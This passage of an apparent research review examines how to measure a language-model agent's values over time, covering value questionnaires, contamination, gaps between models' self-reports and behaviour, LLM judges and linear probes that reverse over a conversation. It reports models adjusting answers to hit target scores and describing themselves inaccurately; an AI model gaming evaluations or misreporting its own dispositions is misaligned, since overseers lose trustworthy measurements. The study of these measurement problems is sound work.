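Lin shares much of this criticism and adopts the same definition of validity, but argues that a missing factor structure may mean the method doesn't suit the model, not that the construct is absent. In one study Lin reviews, values inferred from models' free text instead of their ratings largely reproduced Schwartz's circle. In another, which added detailed scenarios to a personality test, the traits related to each other roughly as theory predicts, with agreeable models scoring low on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy.

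Lin is right that a test's failure on language models doesn't prove that the models lack what it is meant to measure. Meyer and colleagues likewise leave open whether the instruments are at fault or the models have no stable dispositions, and they warn against jumping to the second conclusion.

The two examples do not establish that models have values or a personality. Models learn from text in which kind people are not cruel and adventurous people are not cautious, and they could reproduce these associations without having either trait themselves. Lin makes this point about familiar questionnaires, whose items may be in the training data, and uses the term "measurement phantom" for a regularity in the output that researchers mistake for a psychological trait. The same concern applies equally to the circle of values and the five factors.

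There is also direct evidence that a better-suited instrument isn't enough. The questionnaire in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* covers things that language models actually do, such as refusing too often or adding disclaimers that nobody requested. Its 300 items were given 30 times to each of the 25 models. They yielded five factors that replicated almost perfectly and had alphas of at least .93, which meets the standards that human tests fail. The models' descriptions of themselves still diverged from their behaviour. This gives some support to Lin's hope that structure will reappear with the right method, but structure was easier to achieve than agreement between self-reports and behaviour.

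The dispute matters less to a researcher who follows one agent over time than to one who compares models with people, because the items don't have to work the same way in the agent as they do in people. But the researcher then can't rely on the evidence that psychologists have collected about the questionnaire.

Sühr and colleagues argue that a test may not be invariant even between language models, since developers fine-tune them on different data and to different degrees. The same can be true of two checkpoints of one agent if its weights have changed, so a researcher cannot assume that they are comparable just because they share an origin.

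Sühr and colleagues note that researchers can alter a model's context, training data or weights and give the test again, starting fresh each time. This is an advantage over testing people, whose traits psychologists can rarely change on purpose to see whether the score changes too. If researchers raise the importance of caring in a copy of the agent and its scores on the caring items don't change, the test has failed as a measure of caring, whatever its factor structure.

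## Human value questionnaires given to language models

Unlike most personality tests, value questionnaires based on Schwartz's theory come with a prediction of how the 19 values should relate to one another. Researchers can therefore check a model's answers against this predicted structure before interpreting any single score.

### Which prompts produce the circle

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave the PVQ-RR to six models that are now well out of date: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. Each model answered all 57 items at once, 300 times for each of five prompts. The researchers did this at sampling temperatures of 0 and 0.7 (temperature controls how random a model's output is).

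The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The other four also told the model whom to answer as. One gave a title and surname, one gave an age, gender, occupation and hobby, one used a character that the model had made up earlier, and the last described a person with one particular value, in a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws". Rozen and colleagues call this last method value anchoring. They took the phrases from a different questionnaire, so the prompt did not contain the items themselves.

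For each set of 300 runs, they used multidimensional scaling to map the correlations between the values. They then rotated this map to match the one from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 53,472 people as closely as possible and added up the squared distances between corresponding points, so a perfect match would give 0.

| Prompt | Best match | Worst match |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.42 | 0.92 |
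| Title and surname | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Made-up character | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Value anchoring was the only prompt that brought all six models close to the human circle. GPT-4 did about as well when prompted with made-up characters, and the Gemma models did fairly well with surnames.

The basic prompt produced poor results partly because of the study's design. At temperature 0, the only planned difference between runs was that half used the male version of the questionnaire and half the female one, so even a model with coherent, fixed values would produce no circle. But Rozen and colleagues found that models with this prompt sometimes rated items for the same value inconsistently, which a lack of variation can't explain. They concluded that a language model is not like an individual with one coherent set of priorities.

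The average order of the values was easier to reproduce. For many combinations of model and prompt, its correlation with the human order was above 0.8, with benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. A high correlation can hide a lack of detail. When GPT-4 answered under different surnames at temperature 0, six of the 19 values had exactly the same average score.

### What a recovered circle shows

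Rozen and colleagues also examined why anchoring works. When they anchored a model on one value, it rated that value highest, its neighbours on the circle nearly as high, and the values on the far side lowest. Averaged over all the anchors, the scores roughly followed a sine wave around the circle.

This is enough to produce the whole structure. Suppose the values are evenly spaced, and a model anchored on the value at angle α gives the value at angle θ a score of

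$$m + a\cos(\theta - \alpha),$$

where m is the average score and a is the strength of the effect. If the researcher uses every anchor equally often, the correlation between two values at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is

$$\cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

Neighbours among the 19 values are about 19 degrees apart and correlate at 0.95. Values at right angles to each other don't correlate, and values on opposite sides correlate at nearly −1. A map of these correlations shows the values in a circle, in the predicted order.

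A model can produce it just by applying learned associations between values to the person the prompt describes. All the variation in these data comes from the anchors the researchers supplied.

Models could have learned this circular structure from Schwartz's own publications, which describe it in detail, or from ordinary writing about generous and ambitious people. The questionnaire data can't show which. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a similar structure inside a model. For each of Schwartz's ten original values, it identified a direction in the model's internal activity that was common to expressing the value unprompted and expressing it when prompted. The directions formed clusters consistent with the theory, and two dimensions captured 72.5 per cent of the variance among them. The study interprets this as knowledge of what the values mean. That seems right, but a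 model with this knowledge could still rank the values in any order.

This makes the circle less useful for interpreting an evolving agent's scores. A single sentence in the prompt can raise the score for caring and lower the score for power, the same pattern a real change in values might produce. If the agent has stored a note such as "be supportive towards colleagues" and retrieves it along with the questionnaire, the note may act as a value anchor.

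### Do models remember the questionnaire?

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested how well 21 models knew four published questionnaires, including the PVQ-40, an older version with 40 items for the ten original values. They gave each model five tasks, with the following average results for the PVQ-40.

| Task | Average result |
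|---|---|
| Write out an item, given its number | 1.16 character edits needed per character of an average item |
| Fill in a missing keyword | 59 per cent correct |
| Name the value that an item measures | F1 score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect |
| Give the score for each answer option | Off by 0.12 points |
| Choose the answer that yields a given score | Off by 0.35 points |

Han and colleagues conclude that the PVQ-40 is strongly contaminated, meaning that it appeared in the models' training data, and that models can adjust their answers to reach a target score. GPT-5 missed its targets by 0.02 points on average, and three other models matched theirs exactly.

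The evidence for word-for-word memory is weak. Even the best model's answers needed 0.62 edits per character to match the items. The task may underestimate what models have memorised, because a model could have memorised every sentence but not which one is number 17. Some models also refused, citing copyright. The keyword task gives better evidence, with GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both getting 85 per cent right. But a model can often complete a short sentence about what matters to someone by guessing.

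The other three tasks hardly require memory. Anyone who reads that a man finds it important to help the people dear to him can tell that the item is about benevolence, and anyone who has to produce a score of 6 will choose "very much like me". Running the same tasks on newly written items would show how much of the performance depends on having seen the questionnaire. Until then, the results are better evidence that the items are transparent than that models have memorised them.

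Transparency is probably the more serious problem for repeated measurement. If an agent's weights don't change, whatever it remembers from training is the same at release and in month six, and a constant effect on the score cancels out when the two scores are compared. But an agent that can tell what each item measures can describe itself however its current instructions and notes suggest, and these change. Its memory store may also come to include the questionnaire, its earlier answers or an article about Schwartz's theory.

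### Established items and realistic requests

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares models' questionnaire answers with the replies they are likely to give to ordinary requests. The study used eight open-weight models because its method requires the probability that a model assigns to a text.

The realistic items come from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real requests with five possible replies to each. Some requests come from conversations with chatbots and others from advice columns and online forums. Earlier, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking and filled in a short value questionnaire. If people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with a reply, for example, the dataset labels it as a benevolence reply. Song and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to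 each reply and averaged the log probabilities for each value.

The questionnaire and the realistic replies produced quite different value rankings. The PVQ-40 rankings correlated on average at 0.74 with those from the 21-item version but at only 0.31 with those from the replies, and the latter correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.72 across models. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the replies than in the questionnaire.

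Noise in the reply scores could explain part of this gap. If the questionnaire ranking had a reliability of 0.74 and the reply ranking had one of 0.5, two rankings that truly matched would correlate at about √(0.74 × 0.5) = 0.61. One result that suggests noise is that replies labelled with the same value received no more similar probabilities than replies grouped at random. A text's probability also depends on its length and style, although correcting for length did not remove the gap. The replies do carry information about values. When Song and colleagues used people's ratings instead of the models' probabilities, replies with the same label received similar ratings, and people's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with.

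The models' questionnaire answers were much more clearly structured by value. The value an item measures explained 53 per cent of the variance in a model's PVQ-40 ratings, compared with 23 per cent when items were assigned to values at random. Song and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to obvious clues in the wording. When they asked the models whether an item measured a particular value, the average F1 score was 0.69 for the PVQ-40 and only 0.09 for the realistic replies.

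They then rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. On a personality test, for example, they replaced "talkative" with a description of someone who keeps conversations going. The share of variance explained fell by half for personality, from 49 to 24 per cent, but only from 53 to 43 per cent for the PVQ-40, and in three of the eight models it didn't fall at all (p = 0.078). The rewritten value items were still fairly easy to recognise, so this was a mild test. The result suggests that clues in the wording contribute to the consistency of value scores but doesn't establish how much.

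Telling a model to answer as a member of some group, such as people over 80 or people on the political left, had a similar effect. Its PVQ-40 scores shifted in roughly the same direction as the differences between people in the European Social Survey. Relative to the spread of the profile, the shifts were about three times as large as in people. The reply scores also shifted, but the direction had no overall relation to the human differences.

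### All the items point the same way

Agreement with a PVQ-RR item always counts towards the value it measures. Even agreeing with the negatively worded item "It is important to him never to annoy anyone" raises the conformity score. Rozen and colleagues score each value as the average of its three ratings, without reversing any, and *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also uses a mean rating per value for the PVQ-40. The method that Meyer and colleagues used to separate traits from response bias needs reverse-keyed items, so it can't be applied to the PVQ-RR.

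Items for opposite values, such as caring and power, can't fully replace reverse-keyed items, because the theory only says that opposite values are hard to pursue together. A respondent who rates both at 5 isn't contradicting themselves as clearly as one who agrees both that they are talkative and that they are quiet.

Song and colleagues showed the scale both from low to high and from high to low and averaged the results. This cancels a preference for whichever option comes first or last, but not a preference for the words "like me".

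The usual remedy is to centre the scores by subtracting each respondent's average rating. The following table shows this for an invented questionnaire with four values, each measured by the same number of items. Each cell gives the raw score, with the centred score in brackets.

| Value | At release | Every item rises by 0.4 | Only caring and tolerance rise by 0.4 | Answers become more extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
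| Caring | 5.0 (1.0) | 5.4 (1.0) | 5.4 (1.2) | 5.25 (1.25) |
| Tolerance | 4.6 (0.6) | 5.0 (0.6) | 5.0 (0.8) | 4.75 (0.75) |
| Security | 4.0 (0.0) | 4.4 (0.0) | 4.0 (−0.2) | 4.0 (0.0) |
| Power | 2.4 (−1.6) | 2.8 (−1.6) | 2.4 (−1.8) | 2.0 (−2.0) |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Subtracting each respondent's mean score removes a uniform rise. If only the two most flattering of four values rise, half of their increase remains, and the other two, security and power, appear to fall although their answers did not change. On the full questionnaire, a rise of 0.4 in six of the 19 values would appear as a rise of 0.27 in those six and a fall of 0.13 in the other thirteen. The subtraction alone produces this pattern, which resembles the trade-off between opposite values that Schwartz's theory predicts.

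In the last column, every score has moved a quarter further from the average. An agent that has learned to stop hedging might answer this way. Because the average stays at 4, centring does not remove the change, and the agent seems to care more about others and less about power.

Centring also makes the scores depend on one another. The 19 centred scores add up to zero, so any 18 of them determine the last. If k values have equal variances, their centred scores have an average correlation of −1/(k − 1). This is −0.33 for the four values in the table, even if the raw scores are unrelated, but only −0.06 for 19 values.

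Factor analysis is still unsafe despite this small average correlation. The standard way to fit a factor model inverts the covariance matrix, which is impossible when one variable is an exact combination of the others. Leaving out one value makes the inversion possible, but the omitted value's ratings still affect the remaining scores because they were included in the average that was subtracted. Centring also makes the residuals of different items correlate, because one unusual answer slightly shifts all the other scores.

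A researcher can avoid this by testing invariance on the raw ratings and centring them only to compare averages. But the raw ratings still include any general habit of agreeing, and the test then covers different scores from those used in the comparison. A possible compromise is to keep the raw ratings and add a latent variable for general agreement to the model. With every item keyed the same way, however, this variable is hard to distinguish from a tendency to find everything important.

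### Invariance in two studies from 2026

Researchers who compare models' values have begun to discuss invariance. Didenko and colleagues did so for GYROval, a benchmark of 224 short scenarios with two defensible options each. It measures values on two scales, from sacred to secular and from obedience to emancipation, rather than using Schwartz's values. A model's score on each scale is the share of its answers at one end. Depending on the scenario, the model gives advice, acts as an agent, chooses on someone's behalf or judges what another person has done.

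The ranking of 20 models by score was more stable across roles than chance would produce. Rankings in different roles correlated on average at 0.65 for emancipation and 0.35 for secular values. But the scores themselves changed a lot. Over both scales, models chose the secular or emancipative option 57 per cent of the time when acting as an agent and 80 per cent when judging someone else. Didenko and colleagues conclude that rankings persist through such changes but that measurement invariance does not hold.

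Their test doesn't fully support their conclusion about invariance. They fitted no factor model, and each role had its own scenarios, so the difference between 57 and 80 per cent may come from the scenarios. When eleven of the models answered the same scenarios in Russian, the average shift was only 3 to 4 percentage points. The differences between models are more convincing, because all the models saw the same scenarios. On the emancipation scale, DeepSeek v3.2's score varied by 7 percentage points across the four roles and GigaChat 2 Max's by 46. If some scenarios were simply easier to agree with, we would expect the models to shift by more similar amounts.

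GYROval also shares a weakness with the PVQ-RR. A word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 scenarios, and that option came second in 129 of them. The researchers didn't vary the order of the options in the main study, so a model that tends to choose the second option would look more secular and emancipative than it is.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people in the European Social Survey. The comparison used 47 questions, including the survey's 21 value portraits. The models' answers were closest to those of richer and better-educated people, and closer to those of Swedes than to those of Bulgarians.

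For evidence of invariance, Wightman and colleagues rely on earlier studies of people, which they take to show that the concepts are stable enough across European countries. Those studies support comparing Swedes with Bulgarians, although the survey's longer record shows that even people's answers often lack metric invariance over time. Comparing models with people requires that a rating of 5 mean the same from a model as from a Swede, which the studies don't show.

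The results of Wightman and colleagues illustrate how a model's use of the response scale can affect its alignment score. They measured alignment by how close a model's answer was to each person's, and an answer in the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's. On the questions all ten models answered, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the two highest alignment scores, and these were the two models the researchers described as tending towards the midpoint. They checked that extreme answering did not explain their main findings about social groups. Still, an agent that became more cautious in its answers over six months could seem to move closer to the whole population.

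### Giving one agent the same questionnaire twice

Models differ widely in how much their answers vary when nothing has changed. Wightman and colleagues asked every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer each time on 77 per cent of the questions it answered, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15 per cent. Refusal rates also ranged from 1 to 21 per cent between models, and changes in refusals can affect scores. If an agent starts refusing the items about power, its average rating will probably rise, which would lower its centred caring score even if its answers about caring stayed the same.

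The settings must also stay the same between measurements. In Rozen and colleagues' data, Gemini Pro's centred caring score under the surname prompt fell from 1.56 (third place) at temperature 0 to −0.10 (thirteenth) at 0.7. The same temperature change moved GPT-4's score by only 0.01, so one model's robustness does not predict another's. Presenting the items one at a time also changed some of the results for Llama. Updating an agent's default settings between two measurements could therefore produce what looks like a large change in values.

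Even with identical settings and many repetitions, a changed score may be weak evidence of how the agent responds to people. The closest evidence comes from Song and colleagues, who compared four models before and after training to follow instructions. Across three socially desirable values or traits in each model, questionnaire scores rose in 11 of the 12 cases, while scores from realistic replies rose in seven and fell in five.

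Training did change the replies. Across the ten values, the changes in the reply scores were similar from one model to another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means that two patterns of change have the same shape. A shared change in writing style might explain some of that similarity. But within each model, the changes in the replies were almost unrelated to the changes in the PVQ-40 scores, with an average similarity of −0.10.

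These results cover only four models, and instruction training changes a model far more than six months of notes would. Still, if an agent's caring score rises after its weights have changed, the results give no reason to expect a matching change in its replies to colleagues. It is safer to conclude only that the agent now describes itself as more caring.

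## Measures that do not ask the model about itself

A researcher can measure an agent's values without asking it about them, by reading what it writes, recording what it chooses or examining its internal activity. Each method needs a rule that turns the observation into a value score. The rule is also a value instrument, so the meaning of its scores may change as the agent changes.

### Self-descriptions compared with behaviour

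*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found that models' self-descriptions diverged from their behaviour even on a questionnaire written for language models. The questionnaire's five factors are responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. To observe behaviour, the study gave each model 20 ordinary requests five times, which produced 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all the replies on the same five factors, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

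Averaged over the five factors, the models' self-descriptions correlated with people's ratings at only 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. People's ratings were most reliable for guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse. Their reliability of 0.62 would have allowed a correlation of up to about 0.79 with a perfect self-description, but the actual correlation was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Only verbosity showed much agreement (0.40), and with 25 models the true correlation could still be zero. Self-reported verbosity also barely correlated with the number of words in the replies (0.12).

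Some of this gap may come from the question format. The instrument's items were either direct statements or short scenarios with four options, and the models' rankings on the two types were unrelated even when the items were about the same tendency. The behavioural results also come from only 20 requests.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared established human scales with tasks closer to everyday use. Models filled in a sexism scale and wrote reference letters for men and women. They filled in a racism scale and recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. They also answered a questionnaire about moral concerns and gave advice on real dilemmas. Across 16 models, the scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but filled its letters for women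 with words about warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can hurt applicants.

Jung and colleagues found that sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, close to what theory and studies of people predict. They also found two other expected relations, so the scales would have looked sound if they had been compared only with one another. Scores on different questionnaires can therefore fit a theory without predicting what a model does.

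The negative correlations are harder to interpret. With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and there was only one task for each attitude. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger responses learned in safety training, while a request for a letter does not. If so, the scale measures how a model reacts to sensitive statements, and further safety training could change the score without changing the letters.

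Both studies compare different models, so they can't show whether one agent's self-description and behaviour would change together over six months. They still give a good reason to measure behaviour directly, but what a behaviour indicates can also change over time. Suppose the office agent spends twice as long helping colleagues in month six as it did at release. It may care more about them, it may have learned a skill that lets it help, or they may ask for help more often.

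### From free text to value scores

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method for scoring the values in any text. Its basic unit is a perception, a short statement that makes sense on its own and shows how the writer sees something. One example is "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities", which supports universalism.

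The method first cuts the text into segments, and a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in their study) extracts the perceptions from each segment. A second model, ValueLlama, then estimates whether each perception is relevant to a given value and whether it supports or opposes that value. Ye and colleagues made ValueLlama by training Llama 3 8B further on these two tasks. If the probability of relevance is above 0.5 and the model decides on "support" or "oppose", the perception's score for the value is

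$$p(\text{support}) - p(\text{oppose}).$$

Otherwise the perception gets no score for that value. The writer's score is the average over all the perceptions that got one.

Suppose the office agent tells a colleague to go home and rest while it finishes their report. The first model might extract the perception "My colleague's rest matters more than my own schedule". If ValueLlama assigns a probability of 0.92 to support for benevolence and 0.03 to opposition, the score is 0.89. In another message, the agent refuses to cover for somebody, and the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.51, so the score is −0.31. The agent's benevolence score is the mean of the two, 0.29.

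On 200 test statements, ValueLlama judged relevance correctly in 90 per cent of cases and direction in 91.5 per cent, somewhat better than GPT-4 Turbo. The statements were questionnaire items, which express values more clearly than most office messages.

Ye and colleagues measured the values of 17 models with questionnaires, with ValueBench, an earlier benchmark that builds on questionnaire items, and with their own method, generative psychometrics. With questionnaires and ValueBench, nearly all of Schwartz's values correlated positively across models, as they would if some models were more inclined than others to endorse everything. With generative psychometrics, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tended to correlate positively and distant ones negatively. For four pairs of similar values from different theories, such as individualism and self-direction, the average correlation was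 0.57 with generative psychometrics, 0.21 with questionnaires and −0.01 with ValueBench.

This circular structure may come partly from the scorer, ValueLlama. Ye and colleagues suggest that its scores are more coherent because it learned during training how values relate to one another, and they count this as an advantage. But if ValueLlama tends to score support for benevolence as opposition to power, the scores can form a circle even if the models that wrote the texts have no such trade-off. The circle is therefore weaker evidence about the 17 models than it seems.

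The method also agreed only weakly with another way of scoring text. Ye and colleagues scored 791 blogs both with their method and with a dictionary that counts words related to values. For the four broad groups of values, the two sets of scores correlated at between 0.04 and 0.09. The correlations are positive, as expected, but the two sets of scores share less than one per cent of their variance. The dictionary's flaws may explain most of the disagreement, since it counts a word like "money" even when the writer has only picked some up from the floor.

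A simple classifier that used the scores to predict models' relative safety was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for questionnaire scores. However, the texts came from the models' replies to prompts in the same collection as the safety benchmark, so the classifier had indirect information about how the models handled such prompts.

Even with a fixed scorer, what an agent writes about can affect its score. *STONIC* applied the same two-step method to the free answers of 34 model configurations and reports how often each value appeared separately from how strongly the text supported it. Self-direction appeared most often, in about 28 per cent of cases, but its average support was only 0.30. Universalism appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, with an average support of 0.96. The averaging rule of Ye and colleagues ignores text where a value doesn't appear, so it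 would rank universalism first of the ten values and self-direction ninth. *STONIC* counts such text as zero and ranks universalism ninth and self-direction fifth.

If the office agent moves from handling invoices to welcoming new staff, it will write about people's needs more often. Its benevolence score will probably rise under the second rule, whether or not its values have changed. Under the first rule the score may stay the same, but it could also change, because the few remarks it made about colleagues while handling invoices may have been unusual. Giving the agent the same writing prompts on both dates removes this difference in topic, but the agent may still interpret the prompts differently.

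### Replies labelled by people's own values

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the collection of realistic requests and replies that Song and colleagues used, relies on human responses rather than a model to decide which value a text expresses. An average of 46 people rated how far they identified with each reply. For each value, the collection includes the replies whose ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with the raters' questionnaire scores on that value.

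They chose this method because a reader's opinion of a text can be a poor guide to who agrees with it. When they tested samples from two existing datasets in the same way, only 5 per cent of the labels in one and 10 per cent in the other matched the values of the people who identified with the text. Generating replies with GPT-4o didn't work well either, as only 11 per cent of those written to express a particular value proved to be related to it.

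Some of the new labels are probably accidental. With 46 raters, a reply unrelated to a value will show a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, about 4 per cent of the time. With 520 replies and ten values, chance alone would produce about 220 such correlations, and Han and colleagues found 549. Up to two in five may be accidental, though averaging over many replies reduces their effect.

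In the standard version of Value Portrait, benevolence, security and self-direction scored highest across 44 models, and tradition, power and achievement scored lowest. The models rated how similar each reply was to their "own thoughts", so this version is still a self-report, though with more realistic items. Song and colleagues avoided self-report by measuring how likely a model was to produce each reply.

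Han and colleagues also tried to change GPT-4o's values by instructing it, which is a useful test of the instrument. When told to prioritise universalism, power, hedonism or self-direction, GPT-4o's score for that value rose more than its other scores. When told to prioritise benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Wrong labels on some replies would also explain the result, as would a benevolence score that was already close to its maximum. Whatever the cause, an agent that had learned to be more caring might be scored as more concerned with security.

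The labels suit repeated measurement because they come from a single survey of people and so stay the same when the agent changes. But they only record which people liked a reply, and the agent may like it for a reason that none of them had. For example, an agent that has stored a company's rules between measurements may rate a reply higher for advising an employee to take a dispute to the personnel department, as the rules require.

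### Ratings, choices and free answers to the same situations

*STONIC* allows a direct comparison of several methods. It gave 35 configurations of open-weight models the same 5,144 situations, drawn from four collections of scenarios. The models rated ready-made replies one at a time, chose between pairs of replies, and wrote their own. Separately, they filled in the PVQ-40.

A model's results can differ widely depending on whether it rates replies, chooses between them or writes its own. For a question about a divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a reply about personal growth and a support network. When it had to choose between replies, it preferred a different one, regardless of their order. The answer it wrote itself was about consulting a lawyer, making a plan and regaining control.

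The following table gives the average rank of six of the ten values under each method.

| Value | PVQ-40 (14 configurations) | Ratings of replies (18) | Choices (23) | Free answers (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

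Conformity ranks ninth on the questionnaire and first in the ratings of replies. These ranks are not fully comparable, because the two columns differ in their items and in the models that gave usable answers. Comparisons within each model avoid the difference in models. The median correlation between a model's value rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, 0.44 for ratings and free answers, and 0.04 for the questionnaire and free answers.

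The 0.73 probably overstates how well ratings and choices agree about values. Both profiles use the same value labels for the same ready-made replies, so an error in labelling a reply affects both in the same way and makes them more alike. Free answers don't share labels in this way, because each is a new text with its own labels.

A more direct test checks whether a model chooses the reply it had rated higher, regardless of the labels. *STONIC* found reliable evidence of this in all four collections for ten configurations. Their median rate of choosing the higher-rated reply was about 73 per cent, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Another seven had positive results that failed at least one of the study's criteria, and 18 gave too few usable answers.

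The choice of scenarios also affects which values rank highest. In the free answers, benevolence ranked first in everyday requests for advice, security in dilemmas about AI and in short moral choices, and conformity in a collection of scenarios about daily life. If a researcher used advice questions at release and AI dilemmas in month six, the agent would probably appear to have shifted from benevolence towards security. Using the same scenarios both times avoids this problem, but limits the conclusion to situations of that kind.

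Response bias affects these choices, as it did in the lottery tasks. The order of the options made a significant difference in all 18 configurations with enough data. Ten leaned towards the first option and eight towards the second, and the most extreme chose the first option 66 per cent of the time. Presenting every pair in both orders and counting only the choices that stay the same removes most of this bias.

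Models were more consistent in preferring their own answers. *STONIC* offered each model a choice between its earlier free answer and the ready-made replies. On a scale from −1 (never its own) to 1 (always its own), the median was 0.79 among the 17 configurations with enough data. This preference was often strong even in models whose value profiles differed considerably between methods. Stable behaviour therefore does not guarantee a stable value profile. A model may also prefer its own answer because of its wording.

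### The judge as part of the instrument

People can't read thousands of free answers at every checkpoint, so researchers usually have a judge model score them. The judge has its own counterparts to an intercept and a loading:

judge's score = judge's intercept + judge's loading × caring expressed in the text + residual

The intercept is how high the judge's scores are overall, and the loading is how much its scores change with differences between texts. Suppose the agent's messages express the same amount of caring at release and in month six. At release, the judge gives them an average score of 3.1. By month six the researcher has replaced the judge with a newer model that tends to score higher, and the average is 3.5. Because of this scorer drift, caring appears to have risen by 0.4 although nothing in the agent has changed.

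*STONIC* shows how much results can depend on the scorer. Two models scored the same set of perceptions, which had been extracted once from the free answers. ValueLlama ranked universalism second to last of the ten values, while the other model ranked it first. The rankings differ partly because ValueLlama distinguishes support for a value from opposition to it, while the other model only detects whether the value is present. Both are reasonable ways to score values in text, but a researcher who switched from one to the other between measurements would find a large change even if the answers stayed the same.

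Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an even clearer example in *GenPT*, although they study mental health, not values. They had language models play people with various levels of depression and respond to inkblots, ambiguous pictures and unfinished sentences. A judge model turned the responses into clinical scores and then into a depression level from 0 to 3. The researchers repeated the test after a supportive counselling conversation, which they expected to lower the level.

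Three judge models scored the same responses, and whether the counselling seemed to have any effect depended on the judge. The average depression level changed by 0.80 after counselling when Qwen3-8B scored the responses, by 0.07 with Intern-S1-mini, and not at all with Phi-4-mini.

Wang and colleagues take the large change as a sign that Qwen3-8B better follows what happened in the conversation. That may be true, but in the test without counselling it identified the correct depression level for only 3 of the 15 characters, while the other two judges each got 6 right. With so few characters, the difference could easily be due to chance. All three judges are small models, and larger ones might agree more closely.

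The simplest protection is to store the texts the agent wrote at release and have the same judge score them together with the later texts. If the old judge is no longer available, the new one has to score the release texts again. If the judge tends to score too high or too low, the error cancels out when the two dates are compared, as long as it is the same for both sets of texts.

A fixed LLM judge may not measure an agent the same way over time, because the agent's style can change. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, but people's ratings at only 0.44. If an agent learns to write longer messages, a judge may register a much larger change than people would. In the formula, the judge's intercept differs between long and short texts, so using the same judge does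 not guarantee a fixed intercept.

Human ratings are the obvious check on a judge, and agreement with the agent's self-description is a poor substitute. In the same 25-model study, models' self-descriptions of their responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was just significant (p = 0.04) without correction for multiple comparisons, so it needs replication. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the correlation between self-descriptions and judges' ratings. Language models may share an idea of helpfulness that differs somewhat from people's. An agent's questionnaire scores and a judge's ratings of its helpfulness could then both rise when the people working with it had noticed no change.

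### Linear probes and internal activity

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes it. Researchers can try to read a property such as truthfulness from these numbers without asking the model about it. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot h + b.$$

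Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and s the probe's score. The researcher collects examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and finds the weights that best separate them by label. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it.

Suppose there are two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is zero. Activations of 1.5 and 1 give a score s of 2, which the standard formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>) converts to a probability of 0.88 that the statement is true. Activations of 0.5 and 2 give a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

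Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether such directions keep their meaning. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They gave the model each question once with each answer and trained a probe to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. To follow the probe over a conversation, they subtracted its score for the incorrect answer from its score for the correct one and added up the differences. A negative total means that the probe scores the incorrect answers higher overall.

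In the first experiment, a user declared "opposite day" and asked the model to give the opposite of every real answer. After this request and two examples, incorrect answers lay further overall in the "factual" direction than correct ones. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these probes detected which answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary conversations is usually the true or ethical one.

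They therefore trained a more robust factuality probe on examples from both ordinary conversations and opposite day. It still failed in longer conversations, including one about whether the model was conscious and another in which the model made claims about spiritual energy and finally described itself as a god. The probe continued to work on general science questions, but it reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. The same happened when the researchers replayed a conversation from a different model. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the scores shifted back and forth as it switched sides. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written on request had much less effect.

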